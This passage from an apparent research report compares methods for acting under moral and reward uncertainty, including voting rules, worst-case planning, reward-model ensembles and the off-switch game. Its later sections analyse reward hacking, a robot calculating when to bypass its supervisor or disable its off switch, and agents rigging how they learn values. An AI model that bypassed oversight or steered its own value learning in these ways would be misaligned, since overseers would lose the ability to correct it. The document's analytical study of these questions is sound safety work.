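Nash voting lets a sub-agent exaggerate. A theory that only slightly prefers one action can still put its whole budget behind it. Variance voting removes that freedom by calculating the votes directly from the theory's $Q$-values:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_i p_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\right]$$

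Here $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of theory $i$'s values over the $k$ actions available in state $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method applies the philosophers' variance normalisation to an agent that acts repeatedly. It computes the mean separately for each state, but uses a single $\sigma_i^2$ for each theory, averaged over the states that the agent encounters under its policy.

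Ecoffet and Lehman derive this formula from Nash voting. Suppose each vote uses up budget in proportion to its square, the sequence of states is fixed, and a sub-agent may only shift its $Q$-values and divide them by a constant. Adding the same amount to every action's vote can't change the winner, so the sub-agent should subtract the mean, which is the shift that uses the least budget. It should then divide by the square root of the average variance, which makes its votes as large as its budget allows.

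The full training procedure, Variance-SARSA, learns the values with SARSA and trains a second network for each theory to estimate its variance. If the variances settle, the result is a fixed weighted sum in which theory $i$ has weight $p_i/\sigma_i$.

### Stakes in the trolley problem

In the basic environment, the trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent reaches a switch in time and diverts it towards one bystander. Each training episode draws $X$ at random from 1 to 10 and draws new credences, which the networks receive as inputs. A designer can therefore change the credences later without retraining. Ecoffet and Lehman then ran the trained agent on 300 values of $X$ combined with 300 divisions of credence, and mapped what it did.

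| | Hit 1 person (switch) | Hit $X$ people (do nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −$X$ |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

As $X$ rises, a smaller credence in utilitarianism should be enough to justify flipping the switch. But under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won whatever $X$ was, because sub-agents have no reason to save any of their budgets when there is only one decision to make. The firefighting robot would go left for the same reason.

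Nash voting did respond somewhat to stakes when each episode contained two trolley problems in a row and the sub-agents didn't know $X$ for the second one in advance. If little was at stake in the first, sub-agents did better by saving votes for the second.

Variance voting responded to stakes even in a single decision, because $\sigma_i$ was calculated from all the training episodes together. Utilitarianism's scores are divided by the same $\sigma_i$ whether there are two people on the track or ten, so its vote is nine times stronger with ten. Normalising within a single two-option decision would have hidden this difference in stakes.

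Averaging over states can also let an unlikely theory prevail. Suppose the firefighting robot works in many buildings. In each one, utilitarianism scores the left room 1 point higher. Deontology scores the right room 9,000 points higher in one building out of $n$, and scores the rooms equally in the rest. Utilitarianism's standard deviation is 0.5 and deontology's is $4{,}500/\sqrt{n}$, so in that one building the gaps are 2 and $2\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. With a credence of 0.01, deontology determines the choice there if $\sqrt{n}$ is more than 99, which means such a building turns up less than once in 9,801. The 9,000 cancels out, so deontology prevails because it so rarely ranks one room above the other, which is easier to defend than prevailing because its numbers are large.

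The result would probably be different under Nash voting. Even if deontology's sub-agent saved its entire budget for that building, utilitarianism's sub-agent could outvote it with slightly more than 1/99 of its own budget and would face no opposition anywhere else.

### Compromise

In the double trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the tracks, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit $X$ people. Under deontology, only the harm the agent causes counts, and pushing someone is worse than diverting a trolley.

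| | Push the man | Hit 2 people (switch) | Hit $X$ people (do nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −$X$ |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Flipping the switch scores slightly below the best option under each theory. If $X$ is always 5, the two sets of scores have the same variance, so normalising doesn't change their relative size. Compared with switching, pushing gains 1 point under utilitarianism and loses 3 under deontology, so it wins only if utilitarianism's credence is above 0.75. Similarly, doing nothing wins only if deontology's credence is above 0.75. Between these thresholds, variance voting flips the switch. The agents in the experiment, where $X$ varied between episodes, followed the same general pattern.

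Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never chose the switch under Nash voting. The sub-agent with slightly more credence could always impose its first choice, because it had learned to predict and counter its opponent exactly. To test this explanation, Ecoffet and Lehman trained sub-agents that didn't know whom they were facing. During training, they randomly assigned each one utilitarianism, deontology or an altered deontology that scored the three options at −1, −4 and 0. When utilitarianism then faced ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes chose the switch, because uncertainty about the opponent had made tactical voting harder.

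### The doomsday action and Arrow's theorem

Variance voting has a different fault, which is that adding an action can change the agent's decision even if no theory ranks that action best. Ecoffet and Lehman added an action to the basic trolley problem that harms a large number of people. It scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, and is never the best action under either. In many cases, adding it still changed the agent's decision from flipping the switch to doing nothing, because it raises the variance of utilitarianism's scores more than deontology's, as the gas valve did for the firefighting robot.

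The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simplified version where the agent makes one decision and doesn't have to walk to the switch. The table gives the minimum credence in utilitarianism at which the agent flips the switch.

| People on the main track | Variance voting | Variance voting with doomsday | Nash voting, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% | 50% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% | 50% |
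| 10 | 37% | 78% | 50% |

The doomsday action does not affect Nash voting, because no theory votes for it and so none has to use votes to prevent it. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a designer could remove the action by hand in this example, but would have to keep it if a third theory with a tiny credence favored doomsday.

They explain the pattern with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Three conditions on a voting system seem reasonable:

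- No single voter, fixed in advance, always decides the outcome.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the system doesn't choose B. This is the Pareto condition.
- If the system chooses A over B, adding another option doesn't make it choose B. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no deterministic voting system can satisfy all three when there are more than two options. Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition, at least once training has converged, because an action that scores higher on every theory also has a higher weighted total. It must therefore violate independence in some cases, as it does in the doomsday problem. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence but violates the Pareto condition, since competing players can reach an equilibrium that is worse for all of them, but they don't prove it. They also suggest, without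 testing it, that a sub-agent might steer towards situations where a rival has a lot at stake, so that the rival uses up its budget.

The theorem applies because the theories have no common scale. A weighted sum with fixed units satisfies all three conditions, because adding an option doesn't change the totals of the others.

The Pareto guarantee also assumes that a theory's credence is the same for every action. It can therefore fail under Szabo and Modgil's proposal, in which they multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 for the insulin room alone.

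### Unstable training and small worlds

Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which training with Variance-SARSA never settles on an answer. Two theories have credences of 0.5 each, and the agent's first action gives 100 points to one theory or the other. Only a difference in the theories' variances can break the tie, and that difference depends on the states the agent visits. If the agent favours Theory 2, it reaches a state where the average variances are 1,252 for Theory 1 and 1,300 for Theory 2. Theory 1's lower variance makes its votes slightly larger, so the agent switches to favouring Theory 1. It then reaches a mirror-image state where the variances are swapped, so it switches back.

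An agent that chose each action half the time would be at equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman outline a variant called Variance-PG that could learn such a policy. They expect it always to converge, but they have not proved or tested this. In their experiments, Variance-SARSA was stable except in the guard problem, where it oscillated around an equilibrium.

Nash voting was much less stable. When the researchers put two double trolley problems in a row, its decisions never settled, and they couldn't tell whether an equilibrium existed. A quadratic cost for votes is usually considered better in theory but made training worse, so they used a cost equal to the size of the vote for the main results. For the unstable experiments, they chose the map they judged most representative of the equilibrium instead of the last one. Each result comes from a single training run.

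The environments are tiny grids with a handful of objects, and the two theories consist of a few hand-written numbers. Applying real theories would require recognising an injury, a broken promise or a frightened animal, and Ecoffet and Lehman note that this would need trained classifiers. The credences are also fixed from outside. The experiments therefore compare voting rules under controlled conditions, and offer little evidence about how either rule would work in a robot or a language model.

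### What others have built since

Later researchers have mostly changed parts of the method instead of testing the two voting rules on a larger scale. Some have used language models to produce the scores instead of writing them by hand. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) trains text models on examples of moral judgements from several ethical theories and combines the models' outputs in a credence-weighted sum. The combination agreed with common-sense morality more often than any single model did. But the human evaluation used at most 16 pairs of sentences, and none of the tests involved moral dilemmas, where the method of combining theories matters most.

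In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) first train a reinforcement learning agent on its practical task. A language model then judges the possible actions from five ethical perspectives, and the agent is rewarded for following the combined judgement and penalised for straying too far from what it had already learned. In one task, the agent must cross an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk while comforting crying babies and not waking sleeping ones. It learned this almost perfectly, though agents trained with hand-written rewards did better. The language model's judgements sometimes led it through a sleeping baby's square when an equally short route was free. In a more complex driving task, the agent balanced its goals better than the alternatives did.

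No perspective can dominate that system just because its numbers are large, since each one's numbers for the actions must add up to 1. But Dubey and colleagues set the weights using a technique for merging the readings of several sensors, rather than using credences. The technique gives less weight to a reading that conflicts with the others. That makes sense for a faulty thermometer, but it means a minority ethical perspective would lose influence just for disagreeing, which is hard to reconcile with a proportional say.

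In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) replace credences with rankings. They object that Ecoffet and Lehman require every theory to use utilities and to treat risk by taking averages. Their planner lets stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed, and compares plans by the regrets each plan might justify afterwards. They test it on Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, but a 25% chance that Carla dies.

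*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also uses rankings, in this case of moral norms, and provides 98 trolley-style grid environments for testing agents. In one of them, the norm against personally harming someone has a weight of 200 and the norm of minimising deaths has a weight of 1. Whoever writes the ranking deliberately lets the higher norm dominate, since an improvement of one hundredth on it counts for more than perfect compliance with the lower one.

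The baseline results show that an agent learns little about morality from its task alone. In a scenario where the agent can sacrifice itself, an agent trained only to reach its goal scored 0.192 out of 1 for moral behaviour, while one that moved at random scored 0.955. Subtracting a penalty for moral violations from the reward raised the score to 0.996. This approach did best in every scenario Rosen and colleagues report, but someone has to set the size of the penalty.

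Researchers outside ethics have also given each objective a budget. In *Auction-Based Scheduling*, Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2023) give each objective its own policy, and the policies bid from fixed budgets for the right to choose the next action. A designer can replace one policy without rebuilding the others. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), the winner of each auction controls the agent for several steps. A policy's bid depends on how much better its expected outcome is if it wins control than if it loses, so a policy with little at stake has less incentive to bid high.

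## Planning cautiously and asking when the reward is uncertain

Ecoffet and Lehman's agents were given their theories and credences. A robot that infers its candidate rewards from what a person wrote can also avoid plans that turn out badly under any candidate, or ask the person which candidate is right. Researchers developed both ideas to deal with mistakes in reward functions, and both do this fairly well in simple simulations. But when one candidate is extreme, caution often gives it even more control over the agent's plans, and that control leaves the agent with less reason to ask.

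### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their method inverse reward design. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function that works on maps with grass and dirt, but the robot has never been tested on lava. The robot can safely infer only that the function produces good behaviour on the maps she had in mind.

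Let $w^*$ be the weights Alice intends, $\tilde w$ the weights she writes and $\tilde M$ the training map. If a robot follows $\tilde w$ on that map, its paths have certain average features, $\tilde\phi$. The model assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

In words, Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to better behaviour on the training map, as judged by what she really wants. The number $\beta$ measures her skill. At zero she writes at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one of the best functions available. The robot then reverses the inference with Bayes' rule:

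$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the robot's prior credence in the candidate. $\tilde Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every function Alice could have written. Without this sum, a candidate that gave high scores to every path would seem more plausible for that reason alone.

Suppose the robot can reach the target by crossing eight cells of dirt or four cells of grass, and it loses 1 point per step. If Alice dislikes grass enough to take off another 2 points for each grass cell, the dirt route scores −8 and the grass route −12. If she doesn't mind grass, they score −8 and −4. She writes a reward function that sends the robot along the dirt. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that she would write such a function is about 98% if she dislikes grass and 2% if she doesn't, so if the robot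 started with even odds, it becomes 98% confident that she dislikes grass. It learns nothing about lava, because neither route crosses any.

Calculating $\tilde Z$ is slow, because the robot has to plan a route for every function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, the robot uses only a random sample of the possible functions. In the second, it infers Alice's reward as if she had demonstrated the training behaviour $\beta$ times.

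### Lavaland

They tested the method on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

The task had four versions. In the simplest, the robot could recognise lava, but Alice's function had never been used on terrain that contained it. In another, two sensors agreed about all the training terrain, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In the other two, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. Alice's reward was either a linear function fitted to 1,000 samples of these numbers, or a function of the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target.

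The robot that inferred a range of rewards and planned cautiously entered lava much less often than the one that maximised the written reward, even without a lava detector. With two sensors, it headed for the target that both recognised. The classifier version was much harder for both robots. A classifier not trained on lava has to label it as something else, and on a map with several lava cells, it was quite likely to label at least one as a target.

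These are small grids with linear rewards, and the method can find the intended reward only if it is among the candidates. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no linear function of them would come close to what Alice wanted.

### Planning for the worst candidate

The robot's caution comes from worst-case planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of candidates $w_i$ from the inferred probabilities and chose the path $\xi$ with the best worst case. This can apply to the path as a whole or to each state $s_t$ along it:

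$$\max_\xi \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\xi \sum_{t} \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(s_t)$$

The second version is more cautious because it can use a different candidate for the worst case at each step. Suppose one candidate scores lava at −10 and swamp at 0, and another does the reverse. A path with one cell of each scores −10 on both candidates, so its worst total is −10. Adding the worst score at each step instead gives −20, which is lower than the path's total on either candidate.

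The step-by-step version did substantially better in an early comparison, probably because the robot had only a sample of candidates. Suppose there are five new kinds of terrain, including lava and swamp, and each candidate is independently equally likely to give each one a good or a bad score. Only about one candidate in 32 will give bad scores to all five, and a small sample may not include one. The step-by-step version only needs the sample to include a candidate that gives lava a bad score, a candidate that gives swamp a bad score, and so on, and these can be different candidates.

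### Worse than what?

Unlike the weighted sum, worst-case planning depends on where each candidate's zero point is set. On the firefighting robot's original scores, the worst case is −10,000 for the left room and −1,000 for the right, so it goes right. Adding 10,000 to both of deontology's scores makes them 0 and 9,000. The worst cases are then utilitarianism's scores, −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot goes left, although the difference between the two rooms' scores is unchanged under each theory.

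Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compared each candidate's rewards with a reference point. They tried three:

- **The starting state.** Every candidate scores it at zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree widely.
- **The training behaviour.** The average features of the robot's paths on the training map score zero, so the robot falls back on doing what it did there.
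- **The other available paths.** Each candidate's scores are lower if that candidate offers plenty of reward everywhere, so a path does well if it compares well with the alternatives on every candidate.

The training behaviour worked best as the reference point. The researchers think this was because the test maps were similar to the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path around the lava. They expected the best reference point to vary with the situation.

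The choice of reference point determines which way the firefighting robot goes. If going right is the reference point, it scores 0 on both candidate theories and going left scores 1 and −9,000, so the robot goes right. If going left is the reference point, going right scores −1 and 9,000, so the robot goes left. Whenever there are two options and the candidates disagree about which is better, a worst-case planner picks the reference option, because the other option does worse on at least one candidate, by however little.

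### The most pessimistic candidate

A shared zero would remove this arbitrariness but not domination. To prove that worst-case planning is Pascalian, Szabo and colleagues add a theory that scores every action below the lowest score in the existing pool and puts the current favourite last. The new theory then supplies every worst case, so the robot follows it however low its credence is. (The printed proof singles out the action with the lowest worst case where it needs the one with the highest, but correcting this is easy.)

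Suppose the robot starts with utilitarianism alone, which scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2, and then adds a theory that scores them at −4 and −3. The new theory's stakes are only 1, the same as utilitarianism's. Under the weighted sum, a theory with a credence of 1% would need stakes more than 99 times as large as utilitarianism's to make the robot go right. Under worst-case planning, the new theory makes it go right because its scores are lower than utilitarianism's, even if its credence is one in a billion.

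Optimistic theories have the opposite problem, because a worst-case planner can ignore them. Szabo and colleagues describe a version of deontology that scores the left room at 1,000 and the right at 2,000. A planner considering this theory and utilitarianism goes left, because utilitarianism gives both rooms lower scores than deontology does and scores the left room higher than the right. It would go left even if its credence in the optimistic theory were 0.99.

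The Lavaland robot has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava, because both are new to it and each gets a bad score from at least one candidate reward function. This kind of caution makes most sense when the possible harm from something new is much greater than the possible benefit.

### Between the average and the worst case

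Some cautious rules don't depend only on the specification that gives the lowest score. Conditional value at risk averages an option's scores over the worst part of the credence. If that part is 10%, the designer ranks the specifications from lowest score to highest, stops when their total credence reaches 0.1, and averages those scores, weighted by credence. Using 100% gives the ordinary average, and the result approaches the worst case as the percentage shrinks towards zero.

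For the firefighting robot, the worst 10% consists of deontology's 0.01 and another 0.09 from utilitarianism. The left room scores (0.01 × −10,000 + 0.09 × −1) / 0.1, or about −1,001, and the right room scores about −102. The robot goes right by a margin of 899, compared with 89 under the weighted sum. Deontology has a tenth of the credence in this average, so it would decide the choice if its stakes were more than nine times as large as utilitarianism's. The trimmed mean discards the extreme scores at both ends, whereas this rule keeps only the lowest scores.

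Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study a smoother compromise. In terms of value specifications, an option's score becomes

$$-\tau \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-V_i(a)/\tau}$$

This is what the option would be worth if an adversary could shift credence towards the low scores but incurred a penalty for each shift. The penalty grows with $\tau$, so the formula gives the average when $\tau$ is very large and the worst case as $\tau$ approaches zero. With $\tau$ at 1,000, the robot's left room scores about −5,399 and the right about −19, so this rule also increases deontology's lead.

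Reversing both minus signs gives an optimistic rule, which the paper derives from a different starting point. In the limit, this rule plans for the best case. The robot's best cases are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so it would go left. Since the mathematics allows either rule, a designer who chooses the pessimistic one has to decide that underestimating a reward is safer than overestimating it.

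Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), transform each objective's score separately and add the results. They suggest thinking of each objective as a moral system with some chance of being right. Their most successful transformation was

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

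A score of 3 becomes about 1.4 and a score of −3 becomes about −19, so a large loss on one objective is hard to offset with gains on others. Doing nothing scores zero both before and after the transformation. They tested this on four grid tasks with one reward for completing the task and another for avoiding damage, such as leaving broken bottles on the floor. All the methods eventually learned the tasks about equally well. During learning, the transformation did well in more settings than a method that prioritizes the damage reward up to a fixed threshold.

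The agent's performance still depended on the scale of its rewards. In the task with breakable bottles, its average score during training fell from 5.57 to −4.33 when Smith and colleagues multiplied the damage reward by 100. They designed the formula for scores between about −3 and 3. It would turn deontology's −10,000 into a negative number with more than 4,000 digits, which would remain enormous even when multiplied by any realistic credence. Their sum also doesn't include credences, so an unlikely moral system counts as much as a likely one unless the designer adjusts its scale.

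### Ensembles of learned reward models

Developers of language models face a practical version of this choice. They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The language model may learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. One common defence is to train several reward models separately, called an ensemble, on the theory that they are unlikely to all overrate the same response.

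Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 5 and two score it at −5. Developers have mainly tried combining such scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Here the mean is 3 and the minimum is −5. The variance is about 17.8, so the third method gives about −1.4 with a multiple of 0.25 and −14.8 with a multiple of 1, which is well below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues show that subtracting the variance is exactly right only if the scores follow a bell curve. Their full formula, with the setting equivalent to a multiple of 1, gives about −4.2.

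Letting two of the ten models override the other eight is easier to defend here than letting a moral theory with a credence of 1% override the rest. All ten models estimate the same thing, and training pushes the language model towards responses that get high scores by mistake, so disagreement from a few models is a warning sign of such a mistake. A minority moral theory may be wrong, and nothing has pushed the robot towards options that the other theories overrate.

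Earlier experiments found that these cautious rules reduce the problem but have limits. Hahami and colleagues report that the models in an ensemble can share the same faults, and that using the minimum can do worse than using the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. Ensembles usually have between three and ten members. With five, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71% of its true value. The paper's own contribution is theoretical, and its recommended penalty works only if disagreement within the ensemble tracks real uncertainty.

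Another limit is that ensembles often make training or use more expensive, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes. Some developers save money by having the members share most of one network and differ only in the last layer. In one comparison, members that each had their own small set of adjustments throughout the network did better against reward hacking. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also considers estimating the uncertainty by prompting a language model.

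*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward when the models in its ensemble disagree or when the human annotators do. More data may settle a disagreement among the models, but people may disagree because they have different values. In that case, discounting the reward steers the agent toward actions that people happen not to dispute.

Developers often train a model on fixed data, with a penalty for straying from a reference model, before training it on live feedback. Using an ensemble of three small reward models, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more caution in the first stage can amplify reward hacking in the second, when the model produces responses unlike those the reward models learned from. This challenges the common assumption that a stronger penalty makes the later training safer.

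### Asking before acting

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the inferred probabilities well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined such questions with cautious planning on 12-by-12 grids. Each question presents several reward functions, and for each of several environments the person picks the one that produces the best behaviour. An earlier method, which used a single environment, came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. With ten environments at a time, one question was enough, although it required ten answers.

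While it was uncertain about the reward, the cautious robot took safer routes but earned much less, and sometimes stayed near its starting point instead of going for the goal. Liampas calls this blindness to success. Subtracting the variance balanced safety and reward better than taking the worst case. But the "person" in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward, and real people would find it much harder to compare two lists of weights.

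How much an agent gains by asking depends on what it would do without asking. The following arithmetic is original to this report. If the firefighting robot uses the weighted sum and doesn't ask, it goes right, for an expected score of −11.98. If it could first learn which theory is right, there is a 0.99 probability that the answer would lead it to go left, for a score of −1, and a 0.01 probability that it would still go right, for a score of −1,000. The expected score would then be 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10.99, so a perfect answer raises the expected score by only 0.99.

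The gain is small because the answer changes the robot's choice only if utilitarianism is right, and utilitarianism's stakes are 1. If the robot had been about to go left instead, the same answer would be worth 0.01 × 9,000 = 90. The weighted sum therefore gives the robot about 91 times as much reason to check a choice that utilitarianism favours as one that deontology favours. Asking also takes time. If a minute's delay scored −100 under deontology, it would lower the weighted sum by 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is more than the gain from asking, so the robot wouldn't ask.

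An imperfect answer may be worth nothing. Suppose the robot asks someone who is right 90% of the time, and she says "utilitarianism". Deontology's credence falls from 1% to about 0.11%, but any credence above 0.011% is enough for deontology to decide the outcome, so the robot would go right whatever she said. A single answer can change the robot's choice only if she is right more than 98.9% of the time. With 90% reliability, three independent people would all have to say "utilitarianism".

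A worst-case planner has even less reason to ask. Without asking, the best score it can guarantee is −1,000, by going right. If it asks, the answer may be "deontology", and the best available score is then still −1,000, so asking doesn't improve the score it can guarantee.

Smith and colleagues' rule for consulting a person wouldn't help either. They worry that with many objectives, every action will score badly on at least one, and a worst-case planner will do nothing. Their agent would ask for help when worst-case planning rules out the plan that a plain weighted sum would choose and no other plan is usable. The firefighting robot would never ask under this rule, because its weighted sum and its worst case both favour the right room.

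If the robot can ask without penalty and the answers are reliable, it will still ask, and 99 times out of 100 it will then go left. Asking is therefore a good remedy for reward uncertainty, but it is much less useful for moral uncertainty, where nobody can supply the answer.

### The off switch

People can also answer a robot's question with an off switch, since pressing it tells the robot that its plan was bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would leave the switch enabled. The robot has a plan whose value to the human is $U$, which she knows and the robot doesn't. It can carry out the plan without asking her, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. It can also propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

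If she always judges correctly, she allows the plan only when $U$ is positive, so waiting gives the robot the benefits of good plans without the harm of bad ones. Compared with the better of the other two choices, waiting gains

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U, 0)]\,\big\}$$

The first term is the probability-weighted good the plan might do, and the second is the probability-weighted harm. $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of $U$, $\Delta$ is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

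The same formula applies to the firefighting robot, with going left in place of switching off. Going right is better by 9,000 with probability 0.01 and worse by 1 with probability 0.99. The two terms are 90 and 0.99, so waiting for approval is worth 0.99, the same as a perfect answer. If the robot's supervisor makes the wrong call more than about 1.1% of the time, the robot does better by bypassing her. If deontology's stakes were 1,000 times larger, that threshold would fall to about one mistake in 90,000 decisions.

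This assumes that she makes mistakes equally often whatever is at stake. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of a fallible human, she errs mostly when the decision is unimportant. With their formula and a moderate error setting, she would have about a 27% chance of wrongly letting the robot go right if utilitarianism were true, but almost no chance of wrongly stopping it if deontology were true. Waiting would then be worth 89.73 and going right at once 89.01, so the robot would wait. Its decision to wait depends on its belief that she almost never makes a mistake when the stakes are grave according to deontology.

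Some overseers shouldn't have the final say. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their model to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors. Whether the robot should defer still depends on its confidence in its own judgement and in the human's.

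A designer could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent should neither block its off switch nor press it, and should otherwise do its work. The value of a shutdown command also shouldn't depend on the task, as with an emergency stop on a machine. In the off-switch game it does, since the robot accepts shutdown only because it treats the command as evidence that its plan was bad.

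### When the agent has nothing left to learn

The main objection to relying on an agent's uncertainty is that it may not last. An agent that can learn people's values by watching them may eventually be able to predict whether they would press the switch. It would then learn nothing new from the press and have no reason to wait for it. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of it. In their game, the robot can learn about $U$ only through the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources and then decide for itself.

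Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours machines that are uncertain about human preferences. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This AI has a reason to ask people about colours, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

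One reply is that an agent that has really learned what people value no longer needs correcting, and that it makes no sense to want a rational agent to defer forever to people who know less than it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's values might have a reason to let her stop it, because she might know a fact about the world that it doesn't.

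These replies work if the learning went well. But people want an off switch partly in case it didn't, and an agent that has updated on all the evidence with a faulty method will be just as confident as one that used a sound method. Uncertainty can't replace a sound way of learning values, though it may make an agent easier to correct while its designers are still finding mistakes.

Domination can also persist after all this learning. If deontology still has a credence of 0.02% when there is no more evidence to gather, the firefighting robot goes right. Its stakeholders may press the switch, but the robot has already taken their views into account.

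### Steering the lesson

An agent that judges its actions by whatever values it ends up with may try to influence what it learns. Armstrong suggests thinking of such an agent as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to set the next one's values. An earlier agent can do better by its own standard if it arranges for a later one to have goals that are easy to achieve.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can push it towards a reward function it prefers. They prove that an agent with a riggable process may choose a policy that is certain to do worse on every reward function it is learning about. For example, suppose an agent that leaves the process alone will learn reward A and get an outcome that scores 5 on A and 20 on B. If it interferes, it will learn B and get an outcome that scores 4 on A and 19 on B. The agent judges each outcome by the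 reward it ends up learning, so interfering scores 19 and leaving the process alone scores 5. It therefore interferes, although the outcome is worse on both rewards.

The firefighting robot would have a similar incentive if it could choose whom to ask. Its best possible score is −1 if utilitarianism is its only theory and −1,000 if deontology is. If it will adopt whatever answer it gets, it should look for someone who will say "utilitarianism". Adding 10,000 to deontology's scores would raise that theory's best score to 9,000, and the robot should then look for someone who will say "deontology". Adding a constant to one theory's scores can therefore change what an agent does if the agent can influence its own credences.

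The earlier example of swapping the rewards for a game of chess showed that preventing the agent from changing its average credence isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues want the learning process to be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so learning about it is like learning any other fact. The off-switch game has this property, because how much the human values the plan is settled before the robot moves. But real people's preferences can change, sometimes because of what a machine has said to them.

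They also offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent's goal becomes the reward function it would have learned by following some fixed policy, whatever it actually does. A robot with this goal gains nothing by seeking out a sympathetic stakeholder, because its goal depends on the answer it would have received by asking in the prescribed way. The designer has to choose the policy, and the robot has to estimate what people would have told it under that policy, though it may never ask them.

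## Combining several rewards and moral views in current AI systems

Developers of language models already combine several objectives in training, though seldom because they are unsure which one is right. A model may earn one reward for a correct answer, another for a short one and a third for following a format. These rewards have to be combined into a single number, and one of them may determine it almost alone, which is the same problem the designer of the firefighting robot faces.

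### What the weights mean

Suppose a developer gives brevity a weight of 0.2. In language model training, this usually means that brevity matters a fifth as much as correctness. If 0.2 were a credence, the developer would think there was a 20% chance that users want short answers, and asking users would move the weight towards 0 or 1. If it were the share of users who want short answers, asking again would leave it at 0.2, but the developer could give short answers to those users and long ones to everyone else.

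The formulas look the same in all these cases, but the numbers in them mean different things. Ecoffet and Lehman's credences express belief in a theory, while Szabo and Modgil's mainly represent the share of people who support it. The weights in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) express how much each reward matters. A problem arises when a reward has more influence than its weight was supposed to give it. A large weight on safety is not a sign of domination if the developer wanted safety to come first.

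### How one reward swamps the others

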